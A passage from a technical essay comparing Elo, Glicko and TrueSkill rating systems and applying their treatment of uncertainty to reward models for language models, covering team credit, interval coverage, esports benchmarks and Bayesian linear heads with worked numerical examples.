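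In reward modeling, the closest equivalent to a draw is an annotator judging two responses to be about equally good. Counting this as half a win for each response would pull their scores together, but it would miss the extra precision that TrueSkill gets from a draw.

Microsoft Research notes that strong chess players draw more often than beginners do. TrueSkill's draw margin doesn't capture this, because the modeled chance of a draw between two players of known skill depends only on the gap between their skills. TrueSkill therefore gives two equal grandmasters the same chance of a draw as two equal novices.

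### Eight players, seven comparisons

A match between eight players has 28 possible pairings, but TrueSkill needs only seven comparisons, each between neighbours in the finishing order. Winn explains in *Extensions to the core model* that the others are redundant, because if the first player outperformed the second and the second outperformed the third, the first must also have outperformed the third.

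The comparisons have to be solved together, though, because neighbouring ones share a performance. The update from comparing first place with second depends on the estimate of second place's performance, which also depends on comparing second with third. TrueSkill passes messages up and down the chain of comparisons until the messages stop changing.

In another of Winn's examples, a third player, Steve, starts as the favourite and comes last. Steve's rating drops further if Fred wins and Jill comes second than if those two places are reversed. Fred's skill is well known, so a win for Fred implies that Jill performed below roughly Fred's level and that Steve performed even worse.

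Microsoft Research gives the results of a match among eight newcomers. The winner's rating rises from 25 to 36.8 and the last-place player's falls to 13.2, both with a $\sigma$ of 5.7. The players in fourth and fifth place stay close to 25 but have a lower $\sigma$ of 4.9, because opponents finished both above and below them, whereas the result sets no upper limit on how good the winner might be.

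The seven comparisons give more information than seven separate games. If all eight players are equally strong, there are 40,320 equally likely finishing orders, so learning the order gives $\log_2 40{,}320=15.3$ bits of information, where one bit is the information in a fair coin toss. Seven separate even games would give 7 bits, and 28 games, one for each pair of players, would give 28. The chain gives more than 7 because its comparisons affect each other. If the first player beat the second, the second probably performed below average, so their chance of beating a third equally strong player falls from a half to a third.

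The same counting problem arises when an annotator ranks several responses to one prompt, say A, B, C, D. The usual reward-model loss takes pairs, so a developer might split this ranking into six comparisons and treat them as independent. But if the annotator formed one impression of each response, misreading A would affect all three comparisons that include it. If the four responses are equally good, all 24 orders are equally likely, so the ranking carries about 4.6 bits of information rather than the 6 bits that six independent comparisons would carry.

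Overcounting in this way gives the ranked prompt too much weight in training and makes any error bars too narrow. In the Plackett-Luce model, the logistic version of the ranking model, splitting a ranking of four equally good responses into six independent comparisons makes the error bars about 20% too narrow. With eight responses, they are 39% too narrow. Keeping only the neighbouring pairs and treating them as independent wouldn't solve the problem, because TrueSkill's chain works only when neighbouring comparisons share a performance.

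TrueSkill's chain also goes wrong when several teams tie. Suppose team 1 wins and teams 2, 3 and 4 share second place. The model requires team 2 to be more than $\varepsilon$ below team 1, team 3 to be within $\varepsilon$ of team 2, and team 4 to be within $\varepsilon$ of team 3. Team 4's performance could therefore be higher than the winner's. Nikolenko and Sirotkin, in *Extensions of the TrueSkill Rating System*, found this problem in a Russian quiz game where thousands of teams could share 30 or 40 places. They gave each place its own performance level and required every team in that place to be close to it. The revised model predicted results better than the original in 110 of the last 150 tournaments in their data, and worse in the other 40.

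### Who gets the credit when a team wins?

In a team game, TrueSkill adds up the means and variances of each team's players, and $c^2$ includes one $\beta^2$ for every player. The mean of each player on the winning team rises by $\sigma_i^2 v/c$, so teammates share the credit in proportion to their variances.

Suppose a newcomer and a veteran beat two other veterans. All four players are rated 25, and each veteran has a $\sigma$ of 2. The winning newcomer gains 4.5 points, while the winning veteran gains 0.26. The team did slightly better than expected, and the newcomer's rating is by far the most likely to be wrong, so it changes more. TrueSkill has no information about which teammate played better.

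If two people always play on the same team, the results show only the sum of their skills. Microsoft Research compares this to weighing objects on a balance that takes two on each side. Always weighing the same two together shows their combined weight but not which is heavier. Weighing them in different pairs separates their weights, and Winn points out in *Meeting Your Match* that online teams change often enough to separate players' skills in the same way.

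We can't tell from TrueSkill's stored $\sigma$s whether it has separated teammates' skills. Suppose Ann and Bob start as newcomers and always play on the same team. Even if we learned the sum of their skills perfectly, exact Bayesian updating would leave each with a $\sigma$ of $8.33/\sqrt2=5.9$, because we'd have learned nothing about the difference. TrueSkill updates each player's $\sigma$ separately, and both fall to 5.5 after only four even games against opponents of known strength. Further games would reduce them more. This happens because TrueSkill doesn't store the correlation between their skills, the same omission that affects Glicko's two newcomers who play only each other.

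The features inside a reward model can be as hard to separate as Ann and Bob. If every long answer in the training data is also polite, no comparison can show whether annotators were rewarding length or politeness. The score for a long, polite answer may still be accurate, but the score for a long, rude one is a guess. Herbrich and colleagues had already suggested replacing individual players with lists of features, for example to rank web pages by the words they contain.

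Estimating a player's skill also takes more games when they play in teams. Microsoft Research estimates the minimum at 12 games for one-against-one play, 3 for an eight-player free-for-all, and 46 for two teams of four. These figures assume that the better side always wins, and the real numbers can be up to three times higher.

TrueSkill assumes that a team's skill is the sum of its members' skills. Microsoft Research acknowledges that people may play better with friends than with strangers, in which case TrueSkill gives them a rating somewhere between the two levels. Adding up skills also underrates smaller teams. In Nikolenko and Sirotkin's quiz game, a team of five did nearly as well as a team of six, but the sum predicted a much worse result. Teams with missing players therefore kept doing better than predicted, and their members' ratings rose too far. Correcting for team size helped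 much less than fixing the ties. The version with both corrections did better in 75 tournaments, while the version that fixed only the ties did better in 70.

In *Evaluating Team Skill Aggregation in Online Competitive Games*, Dehpanah, Ghori and colleagues (2021) compared the sum with rating a team by its best or worst member. They favoured the best member, but the evidence is mixed. With TrueSkill ratings, the best-member rule beat the sum by half a point out of 100 on a measure of ranking quality in PlayerUnknown's Battlegrounds, a last-team-standing game. In the shooter Counter-Strike, the sum predicted 64.3% of matches correctly and the best member 62.7%. In League of Legends, both were right about half the time. For a group of top players in that game, the best-member rule reached 76%, against 60% for the sum, but Dehpanah and colleagues had chosen those players by their latest ratings,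 so the test used players already known to have done well.

### TrueSkill 2

TrueSkill uses only who was on each team and where each team finished, so a team that scores ten times as much as its opponent gets the same credit as one that wins by a single point. *Score-Based Bayesian Skill Learning* (Guo) extended the model to use scores and gave each player separate attacking and defensive skills. The extended model predicted win probabilities better than TrueSkill when data were scarce.

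*TrueSkill 2* (Minka, Cleven and Zaykov, 2018) added evidence about each player: how many kills they scored, how often they quit, whether they had joined with a squad, and their experience and skill in other game modes. It correctly predicted 68% of results in past matches from the shooter Halo 5, compared with 52% for TrueSkill.

The 52% is low partly because Halo 5 used TrueSkill to pair evenly matched teams, which removed most of the differences TrueSkill could detect and left the ones it couldn't. The games blogger gamer_152 describes some of these in an article also called *TrueSkill*. Players in squads of four won 5% more often than TrueSkill predicted. Win rates varied by up to 13% with a player's rate of kills, while TrueSkill predicted a difference of only 2%. It also gave people who quit a match the same credit or blame as those who stayed. After Halo 5 adopted the new system in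 its unranked modes, its matchmaking designer reported that the weakest tenth of players went from winning 37% of matches to 50%.

Microsoft Research had earlier rejected individual statistics because it expected players to chase them. If carrying the flag earned points, people would rush for it rather than defend their teammates, and some might kill a teammate who was carrying it. This is similar to overoptimisation in a language model, where a measure that predicts quality well becomes less reliable once the model is optimised for it.

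Halo Infinite, a later game in the series, gives each player a hidden TrueSkill 2 rating and a separate visible rank. According to Halo Waypoint's *Closer Look*, the hidden rating can rise after a loss if the player performed well. The developers thought this wouldn't make sense for a visible rank, so that rank never rises after a loss. At first, individual statistics also strongly affected how much the visible rank changed. Players complained that the statistics missed things like communication and positioning, and Unyshek announced in *Matchmaking & Ranked Improvements* that the team's result would count for more than personal performance in the visible rank.

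## Do ratings that track uncertainty predict results better?

Error bars on ratings are accurate if about 95% of the 95% intervals contain the player's true strength. Keeping the error bars could improve predictions even if they are inaccurate, and accurate error bars might not improve predictions, so accuracy and better prediction need different evidence.

### Are the error bars the right size?

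Nobody can observe a chess player's true strength, so the direct way to test a rating system's intervals is to simulate players whose strengths are known. The tester generates game results from the model, runs the rating system on them and measures the coverage, which is the share of intervals that contain the true strength. When Glickman did this for Glicko, the nominal 95% intervals had a coverage of 94% to 95% in a test with one rating period, and 91% to 95% in tests with several.

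Exact Bayesian updating with the right prior would give 95% coverage on average, so Glicko's approximations probably explain the shortfall. For the newcomer who beat an established player, Glicko's 95% interval runs from 1189 to 2161, but the exact posterior puts only about 92% of its probability in that range. Each period also starts from the previous period's RD, so an RD that is too small gets carried forward. The errors are still modest, since an RD that is 14% too small is enough to reduce coverage from 95% to 91%.

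Intervals from fitting all the games at once also do well. *Inference in a generalized Bradley-Terry model for paired comparisons with covariates* (2025) simulated a league of 30 teams in which every pair met four times, roughly as in American professional basketball. Over 10,000 simulated seasons, coverage was close to 95%. *CoArena* (2026), which rates AI agents from votes, followed one agent through a simulation. Its 95% interval shrank from ±112 Elo points after 100 votes to ±41 after 600, and contained the true rating at all 30 checkpoints. These checkpoints are weaker evidence than 30 independent tests would be, because they all came from a single run and each reused the earlier votes.

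*Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026) points out that intervals which are right 95% of the time for each model may be right less often for a model chosen because of its rank, such as the one at the top of the table. Suppose 20 players are equally strong, and each has an independent maximum-likelihood rating with a standard error of 50. The highest rating will be about 93 points too high on average, and its 95% interval will contain the true strength only 60% of the time. Intervals wide enough to be right for all 20 players at once avoid this problem.

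These simulations also assume that the model is correct. Tang and colleagues constructed a five-player example where it is wrong. Player 2 would beat player 3 in 60% of games, but the matchmaking never pairs them. Player 3 plays only player 5, the weakest, and wins 99% of the time. Player 2 beats player 4 in 70% of games, and player 4 beats player 5 in 51%. Bradley-Terry adds up the gaps along this chain and puts player 2 only 0.89 natural units above player 5, while player 3 is 4.60 above. It therefore gives player 3 a 98% chance of beating player 2, when the true chance is 40%.

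After 10,000 simulated games, the 90% intervals were 0.72 to 1.17 for player 2 and 4.18 to 4.68 for player 3. These intervals put the two players in the wrong order, even though they look conclusive. More games would narrow them without correcting the order. The intervals measure how much the estimates would change with a new sample of games from the same matchmaking, not how wrong the model is.

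### Halo 2

Herbrich and colleagues compared TrueSkill's predictions with Elo's on thousands of games from a trial release of Halo 2, an Xbox shooter. They gave Elo a K-factor equivalent to 24. For games with more than two players, they gave each player the average of the Elo updates that player would have received against each of the others.

| Game type | TrueSkill, all games | Elo, all games | TrueSkill, on Elo's closest games | Elo, on TrueSkill's closest games |
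|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Head to head | 32.44% | 33.24% | 30.83% | 40.57% |
| Eight-player free-for-all | 30.82% | 32.14% | 35.64% | 38.30% |
| Small teams (4 v 4) | 35.23% | 34.92% | 37.17% | 42.55% |
| Large teams (8 v 8) | 38.15% | 39.49% | 29.94% | 44.12% |

The percentages are prediction errors, the share of teams that a system put in the wrong order before the game. Over all games, the two systems have similar errors. TrueSkill's error is about 1.3 percentage points lower in free-for-all and large-team games, and slightly higher in small-team games. Head-to-head games are the cleanest test of tracking uncertainty, because they don't involve TrueSkill's team model. In those games, TrueSkill's error is 0.8 points lower.

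These errors are hard to interpret on their own, because even a perfect system would be wrong half the time if matchmaking had paired everyone with an exact equal. Herbrich and colleagues added a "challenged" test, shown in the last two columns. They took the 20% of games that each system rated as most evenly matched and used the other system to predict the results. If those games really were even, the other system should do little better than guessing. In large-team games, TrueSkill correctly predicted 70% of the games Elo rated as most even, while Elo correctly predicted only 56% of the games TrueSkill rated as most even. TrueSkill did better on this test in all four game types, including the one where its ordinary predictions were worse.

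The two systems faced different games, so the test measures how well each one finds even matches rather than how well it predicts games in general. Elo picked the games with the smallest rating gaps. TrueSkill picked those with the highest match quality,

$$q=\sqrt{\frac{2\beta^2}{2\beta^2+\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2}}\;\exp\!\left(-\frac{(\mu_a-\mu_b)^2}{2(2\beta^2+\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2)}\right),$$

which falls when the means are far apart and also when either player is uncertain. Two newcomers with the same default rating are a perfect match under Elo. On TrueSkill's later Xbox Live scale, their match quality is only 0.45, because one of them may be far stronger than the other. Two veterans with $\sigma=1$ would have to be 7.5 points apart to score that low, and the stronger one would then win 89% of the time.

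Herbrich and colleagues also compared how well the systems' match-quality scores picked out even games, using draws as the sign of an even game. TrueSkill was clearly better in free-for-all and head-to-head games but worse in small-team games. They suspected this was because most of the small-team games were capture-the-flag, where a team's performance may not be the sum of its members' performances.

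### Twenty esports

Thorrez's *EsportsBench* provides broader evidence than one game's trial release. It tested 11 rating systems on professional and amateur tournament results from 20 video games, some going back more than two decades. Thorrez tuned each system separately for each game, trying 1,000 random settings and then 1,000 more near the best of them. He then tested the systems on the final year of results, and each system made all its predictions for a week before receiving any of that week's results.

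The main measure was log loss, the same cross-entropy that reward models minimise. Lower is better, and giving each player a 50% chance in every match scores 0.693. Averaged over the 20 games, Elo scored 0.6083, TrueSkill 0.6028, Glicko 0.6005 and Glicko-2 0.6004. Glicko-2 also picked the winner in 66.0% of matches, compared with 65.1% for Elo.

The improvement is small but consistent. Glicko had a lower log loss than Elo in all 20 games, and TrueSkill did in 19. The biggest gain was in the Halo series, where Glicko reduced the loss from 0.588 to 0.572. Thorrez notes that every game has a long tail of competitors who appear only once or a few times, often because they lost in the first round of an open tournament. The fighting game Guilty Gear has 5,717 competitors and fewer than 20,000 matches, so the average competitor played about seven. A large first adjustment should help most when competitors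 play so few matches, although the gain in Guilty Gear was only 0.002.

Tracking each player's uncertainty explains at most part of the gain. A system called GenElo gives all players the same fixed variance, so it treats a newcomer's rating as no less certain than a veteran's. It still scored 0.6045, about halfway from Elo to Glicko-2. Some systems that track each player's variance did worse than GenElo, and one of them, at 0.6078, barely improved on Elo. Glicko also processed each week's matches as a batch, an advantage that has little to do with uncertainty. The other systems updated after each match, which Thorrez thinks may have made their ratings less stable.

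### When Bradley-Terry is wrong

Elo, Glicko and TrueSkill assume that a single number describes a player's strength. Tang and colleagues tested whether that assumption holds in practice, and whether predictions get worse when it doesn't. They used eight datasets: online chess and Go, Scrabble, StarCraft, professional tennis, the board game Renju, the card game Hearthstone (with 27 types of deck treated as the players), and Chatbot Arena votes on language models.

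To test Bradley-Terry, the researchers split each dataset's games into two random halves and estimated ratings from the first half. They then fitted the second half twice, once with plain Bradley-Terry and once with two extra terms built from the first half's ratings. If Bradley-Terry is correct, the odds of a game depend only on the gap between the two players' true strengths, so the extra terms should improve the fit only by chance. In six of the datasets they improved it by far more than that, and the test rejected Bradley-Terry. Rejecting it for Hearthstone and Chatbot Arena required a second version of the test, built to detect cycles like those in rock-paper-scissors.

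With 11.6 million chess games, a test can detect even a slight departure from the formula, so a rejected model may still predict well. Tang and colleagues therefore also compared the systems' log losses, with each system predicting every game before learning from its result.

| Dataset | Games per player | Elo | Glicko | TrueSkill | Elo2k | Pairwise |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| StarCraft | 39 | 0.5713 | 0.5689 | 0.5828 | 0.5832 | 0.6753 |
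| Renju | 50 | 0.6039 | 0.6100 | 0.5995 | 0.6109 | 0.6688 |
| Tennis | 53 | 0.6242 | 0.6232 | 0.6209 | 0.6365 | 0.6820 |
| Go | 60 | 0.6443 | 0.6375 | 0.6321 | 0.6372 | – |
| Chess | 125 | 0.6391 | 0.6349 | 0.6308 | 0.6387 | – |
| Scrabble | 201 | 0.6730 | 0.6766 | 0.6756 | 0.6787 | 0.6894 |
| Hearthstone | 4,626 | 0.6898 | 0.6893 | 0.6894 | 0.6847 | 0.6853 |
| Chatbot Arena | 23,157 | 0.6607 | 0.6602 | 0.6611 | 0.6611 | 0.6619 |

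Elo, Glicko and TrueSkill gave such similar results across the experiments that Tang and colleagues treated them as one family. Each beat the other two on at least one dataset. Their averages over the eight datasets were 0.6383 for Elo, 0.6376 for Glicko and 0.6365 for TrueSkill, so tracking uncertainty helped much less here than in EsportsBench.

Part of the reason is probably that Tang and colleagues gave Elo a step size that shrinks over time, which provides some of the benefit of a falling RD. Their formulas for Glicko and TrueSkill also don't increase uncertainty between games, as the systems usually do, so both would have become slow to follow players who improved. The average player also had at least 39 games, so there were fewer newcomers for an RD to help with.

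The last two columns of the table show systems that can represent more than Elo can. Elo2k gives each player several numbers instead of one, which lets it represent cycles. Pairwise keeps a separate win rate for every pair of players and starts each pair at five wins out of ten imaginary games. In each of the first six datasets, at least one of the simpler systems beats both, though Elo2k beats plain Elo narrowly in chess and more clearly in Go. The richer systems beat the simpler ones in Hearthstone, with thousands of games per deck. They gain nothing in Chatbot Arena, where even the best Elo2k fit in hindsight is hardly better than the best Bradley-Terry fit.

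Tang and colleagues explain this by splitting a system's total loss into two parts. The first is the loss that the best fixed version of the model would have had in hindsight, which is lower for richer models. The second is the extra loss from having to learn that version from the games, which is higher for richer models. They simulated 100,000 games from rules that violate Bradley-Terry. With 1,000 players there are 499,500 possible pairs, so Pairwise has only about one game for every five pairs, which is almost nothing to learn from. With 100 players it has about 20 games per pair. Elo did well in the larger, sparser group, but the richer systems could outperform it in the smaller one. In the real datasets, the loss from learning was typically the larger part below about 2,000 games per player.

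Storing an RD adds comparatively little to the work of learning ratings, because Glicko calculates it from how many games a player has had and against whom instead of fitting it as a free parameter. But the RD doesn't let Glicko represent anything that Elo can't, so it doesn't help with games that Bradley-Terry describes badly.

### Ranking twenty reasoning models

The RD should matter least when every competitor has plenty of data. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* applied 72 ranking methods to the results of 20 language models, each of which attempted every problem in four mathematics contests 80 times. For the rating systems, solving a problem that another model failed counted as a win against that model. The study compared each method's ranking with a ranking by average accuracy over all the attempts, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed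 ones.

When the methods used all 80 attempts, their average agreement with the reference was between 0.93 and 0.95 in each contest. On the hardest contest, 34 methods reproduced the reference order exactly, including versions of Elo, Glicko and TrueSkill. Every model had made the same number of attempts at the same problems, so there were no poorly measured newcomers for an RD to identify.

How the study treated draws made more difference. When the study pooled the four contests and counted a problem that both models solved or both failed as a draw, Glicko still matched the reference exactly. Elo with the same rule was among the methods that agreed least with the rest. A likely cause is Elo's constant K-factor, which keeps giving the most recent games a large influence.

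Some disagreements between rankings would remain however much data we collected. The study gives an example with eight problems. Model A alone solves three of them, A and B both solve another three, and B and C both solve the last two. A has the best accuracy, with six correct to B's five, and beats B three to two on the problems that only one of them solves. Yet Bradley-Terry puts B slightly ahead, because A lost to C twice and B never did. Repeating the same pattern a million times would shrink the error bars almost to nothing, but B would still be ahead.

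With only one attempt at each problem, accounting for uncertainty had more effect, mainly on how stable the rankings were. In the pooled contests, ranking by plain accuracy gave an average agreement of 0.865 with the full reference, so about 13 of the 190 pairs of models were in the wrong order. Another method estimated the models' abilities and the problems' difficulty together, then ranked the models by the lower end of an interval for ability. Its agreement averaged almost the same, 0.864, but varied less from one set of attempts to another, with a standard deviation of 0.035 compared with 0.049 for plain accuracy.

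A prior can make a ranking more stable but less accurate. The study also tried a prior based on one extra attempt per problem, in which the model always chose its most probable next word. This prior reduced the variation in agreement by 16% to 52%, depending on the contest. Average agreement rose on three contests but fell on the hardest, where the extra attempts were a poor guide to the models' usual performance. In the pooled data, the prior lowered agreement from 0.865 to 0.786.

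### Why the average barely moves

Glicko's own formula shows why the gains in prediction are so small. For the player rated 1900 against the one rated 1700, Elo's forecast was 0.760, and Glicko's was 0.650 when both had an RD of 350. If Glicko's forecast is the correct probability, using Elo's instead raises expected log loss by 0.030. When both have an RD of 50, Glicko's forecast is 0.755, and using Elo's raises expected log loss by about 0.00007. Most games in a mature rating pool are between players with low RDs like these. Even if one game in twenty were between two newcomers with this rating gap, Glicko's more cautious forecasts would reduce average log loss by only 0.0015. Glicko's faster learning improves prediction further, but also mostly in a player's first games.

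Newcomers' games are a small share of the total, so average accuracy is a poor measure of how well a system handles newcomers. Herbrich and colleagues looked at how players with very few games fared in Halo 2's head-to-head games when each system accepted only matches it rated as even. With TrueSkill, most of these players had between a 35% and 65% chance of winning.

Other work shows the same contrast between intervals and rankings. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) ranked language models using the verdicts of other language models, and allowed for doubt about how good those judges were. This dramatically improved how often the intervals contained the models' true ranks, while the rankings themselves improved more modestly. (Whether a reward model's own error bars are accurate is a separate question, with its own tests.)

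How much a rating's uncertainty matters depends on the decision. Suppose a veteran and a newcomer are both rated 2050, with RDs of 30 and 200, and each plays an opponent whose strength is known to be exactly 2000. Glicko gives the veteran an expected score of 0.57 and the newcomer 0.56, so someone forecasting the games could ignore the RDs. Now suppose a tournament wants to admit only players whose true strength is above 2000. The veteran has a 95% chance of qualifying, and the newcomer has a 60% chance.

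## Can a text that has never been compared have an uncertain score?

A chess player plays hundreds of games, and each one improves the estimate of that player's strength, but a language model's response usually appears in only one comparison. The policy also keeps generating new responses, so most of the texts that a reward model scores during training didn't exist when the annotators made their comparisons. Liu and colleagues note in their 2026 review of RLHF that standard ranking models estimate fixed scores for a fixed set of items, whereas a reward model has to estimate a function of the prompt and the response. The prompt matters because "Paris" is a good answer to one question and a bad answer to most others.

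### One row per text

Glicko gives every player a rating and an RD, but preference datasets usually have too few comparisons to do the same for every text, as Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) explain in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*. In the Chatbot Arena data they cite, 130 language models had taken part in more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 per model. A typical preference dataset with $N$ responses has only $N/2$ comparisons. Estimating $N$ separate ratings well takes at least on the order of $N\log N$ random comparisons. For 100,000 responses, that is roughly a million (ignoring constant factors), but the dataset would have only 50,000.

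Without a prior, the table fails completely. Every text has either won its only game or lost it, so the best-fitting gap between the two texts in each pair is infinite. A prior makes the gaps finite, but one comparison still says very little. Suppose the prior for each text's score has a standard deviation of 1, in natural units. The difference between two scores then has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.41. A comparison between two evenly rated texts adds a precision of $p(1-p)=1/4$, so the new standard deviation is

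$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1/2+1/4}}=1.15.$$

Even this makes the table look slightly better than it is, because the exact posterior has a standard deviation of 1.21. Each text's own RD falls only from 1 to 0.91.

We would need about 98 comparisons of the same two texts to get the standard deviation of the difference down to 0.2. Each comparison would probably need a different annotator, because in Sun and colleagues' account of annotation, a given annotator always makes the same choice between the same two texts, and the randomness comes from which annotator we ask.

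We would learn nothing about the next text from all that work. A response that isn't in the table gets a score of 0 and an RD of 1, whether it is excellent or gibberish, and however many comparisons the dataset holds.

### Uncertain weights

Sports analysts have a similar problem when a new team joins a league. They can still make a forecast from what they know about the team, such as its players and its funding. Sun and colleagues trace the statistical version to a 1973 paper by Springall, which made each item's Bradley-Terry score a weighted sum of its features. Herbrich and colleagues had the same thing in mind when they suggested ranking web pages by their words. The last layer of a reward model typically has this form already:

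$$r(x,y)=\theta^\top z(x,y),$$

where $z(x,y)$ is the list of features that the network computes from a prompt and response, and $\theta$ is the list of weights. If we know how uncertain the weights are, we can work out how uncertain any score is.

This takes three steps, and the result is called a Bayesian linear head. We start with a prior in which each weight is normal with mean 0 and variance $1/\lambda$. Next we write down how well a set of weights fits the comparisons. For comparison $i$, let $u_i$ be the winner's features minus the loser's, and let $p_i=1/(1+e^{-\theta^\top u_i})$ be the probability that the model gives to the actual winner. Up to a constant, the negative log of the posterior is

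$$-\sum_i \ln p_i+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2 .$$

This is the usual reward-model loss, summed over the comparisons, plus a penalty on large weights. The weights $\hat\theta$ that minimise it are the single best estimate. Finally, we measure how sharply the function curves around that minimum, by differentiating it twice:

$$H=\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,u_iu_i^\top+\lambda I .$$

The Laplace approximation treats the posterior as a normal distribution with mean $\hat\theta$ and covariance $H^{-1}$. A weighted sum of normal variables is also normal, so the score of any text has mean $\hat\theta^\top z$ and standard deviation

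$$\sigma(x,y)=\sqrt{z^\top H^{-1}z}.$$

$H$ is a precision matrix, and its formula adds precisions as Glicko does. The prior contributes a precision of $\lambda$ in every direction. Each comparison adds precision only in the direction in which its two texts differed, and it adds most when the outcome was hard to predict.

The earlier example of long, polite answers shows how this works. Suppose a reward model has two features. Length is 1 for a long answer and 0 for a short one. Tone is 1 for polite, 0 for neutral and −1 for rude. All 100 comparisons set a long, polite answer against a short, neutral one, and annotators prefer the long, polite answer 60 times. With $\lambda=1$, both weights come out at 0.20, and each comparison has $p(1-p)=0.24$, so

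$$H=\begin{pmatrix}25&24\\24&25\end{pmatrix},\qquad H^{-1}=\frac{1}{49}\begin{pmatrix}25&-24\\-24&25\end{pmatrix}.$$

A short, neutral answer has zeros for both features, so its score is always 0 and the other scores are relative to it. Here are three new texts that nobody has compared:

| New text | Features | Score | SD before any comparisons | SD afterwards | SD from the diagonal of $H$ alone |
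|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Long, polite | (1, 1) | 0.40 | 1.41 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Short, polite | (0, 1) | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.20 |
| Long, rude | (1, −1) | 0.00 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 0.28 |

The 100 comparisons measured the total effect of length and politeness quite precisely, so the score of the long, polite text has a small standard deviation even though no annotator has seen the text. The score of the long, rude answer depends on how much of that total comes from each feature, and its standard deviation is the same as before the comparisons.

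If we keep a separate precision for each weight and discard the rest of $H$, the long, rude text looks as well measured as the long, polite one, as the last column shows. So the off-diagonal entries are worth storing, and for a last layer this is practical. With 4,096 features, $H$ has about 17 million entries. For all the weights of a 7-billion-parameter network, it would have about $5\times10^{19}$. Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, therefore compute the exact curvature only for the last layer, which has roughly 512 parameters in their small language model. They do this after ordinary training, without changing the reward model.

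*RewardUQ* also leaves out the factors $p_i(1-p_i)$, which avoids recalculating them whenever the weights change. A comparison that the model predicted with 95% confidence then counts as much as a 50-50 one, when it should count about a fifth as much. In the example above, this would halve the long, polite text's standard deviation to 0.10 but leave the long, rude text's at 1.41. Doubling all the error bars would correct the first number but make the second twice as large as it should be.

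A thousand comparisons can add precision in at most a thousand directions. If a head has 4,096 weights, the belief is still just the prior in at least 3,096 independent directions. A new text whose features lie mostly in those directions gets a wide error bar, and its width depends on the choice of $\lambda$.

### Back to a rating table

If each item has a feature of its own, the weights are ratings again, and $u_i$ has a 1 for the winner, a −1 for the loser and zeros elsewhere. The diagonal entry of $H$ for player $j$ is

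$$\lambda+\sum_{\text{games of }j}p(1-p),$$

which is the prior precision plus the information in the player's games. Glicko uses the same sum when it knows the opponents' strengths exactly. The off-diagonal entry for two players is minus the information in the games between them. These entries produce the correlations that Glickman tracked in 1993 and that Glicko ignores.

For two texts and one even comparison, $H$ has 1.25 on the diagonal and −0.25 off it, and its inverse again gives a standard deviation of 1.15 for the difference between their scores. A new text adds a feature that has not been part of any comparison. Its row of $H$ is zero except for $\lambda$ on the diagonal, so its score keeps its prior whatever happens to the other texts. Using a rating table therefore amounts to assuming that no two items have anything in common. A Bayesian linear head can learn about a new text from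 earlier comparisons only through the features it shares with the texts that people compared.

### When the features miss the difference

That dependence on features is also the method's main weakness. Suppose one of the long, polite answers recommends ten times the safe dose of a drug. Neither of our features reflects the mistake, so the answer still has features (1, 1), a score of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.20. If we compare it with an otherwise identical answer that gives the right dose, the difference in score is 0 with a standard deviation of 0. The formula therefore implies certainty that the two answers are equally good, when in fact the features just don't capture the difference between them.

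Real reward models have far more features, but the same failure can occur in a milder form. RM-Bench, a benchmark used in *RightDiff* (2026), tests for it with deliberately inserted errors, because reward models can be insensitive to small differences in content. It also tests whether style affects their scores. Its hard comparisons pair a correct answer in a plain style with a wrong answer that is longer or more heavily formatted (*Patterning in Practice*, 2026). A reward model that relies on length or formatting does poorly on these. If long answers won most of the training comparisons, a Bayesian linear head on such a model could score the wrong answer higher with little uncertainty, because it would have plenty of evidence about the weight on length.

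Training a network to predict preferences can make matters worse, because it can discard features that would mark a text as strange if they don't also help predict which text won. Thakur, Lorsung and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty-Aware (UNA) Bases for Deep Bayesian Regression using Multi-Headed Auxiliary Networks*, found that Bayesian linear regression on features learned in the usual way drastically underestimates uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs. *BaCOUn* (2020) describes a similar problem in classifiers, where the learned features can support a boundary between two classes but not one around the data that would separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. Neither paper studied reward models, and a language model's features come from reading a huge variety of text, so they may keep more of the necessary information, but we couldn't tell from $H$ if they didn't.

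$H$ also treats the features as fixed. A different training run would have produced different ones, and a posterior over the last layer's weights leaves out that uncertainty. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seeds, and turned each into reward models. The reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary held-out comparisons, but two with different pretraining seeds disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 summaries was best.

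*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result about how far a reward model's weights would have to move before a response that scores above its group's average fell below it. To a first approximation, this distance is never longer when all the weights can move than when only the last layer's can, because the other layers can only add to the score's sensitivity. Analyzing the last layer alone therefore never understates a score's robustness and usually overstates it.

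### Offsets between ensemble members

An ensemble of several reward models, or of several output heads on one network, avoids some of these problems. The spread of the members' scores is the uncertainty estimate. If the members have different features, their disagreement can reflect uncertainty about the features as well as the weights. But the spread is easy to misread, because the zero point for each prompt is arbitrary and can differ between members.

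Suppose three reward models score two responses to the same prompt:

| | Response A | Response B | A minus B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Model 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Model 2 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Model 3 | −1 | −2 | 1 |
| Standard deviation | 3 | 3 | 0 |

All three models give A a 73% probability of beating B, which is all that the comparisons could determine. The spread of 3 in each response's scores comes entirely from the models' arbitrary zero points. A training method that penalised uncertain scores would penalise both responses heavily for no reason. Taking the lowest of the three scores as a cautious estimate would be no better, because that score would always come from model 3, however the other two ranked the responses. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that such offsets make both the minimum and the median of an ensemble meaningless.

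Their remedy is to add a small penalty to each model's loss,

$$\eta\,\bigl(r(x,y_w)+r(x,y_l)\bigr)^2,$$

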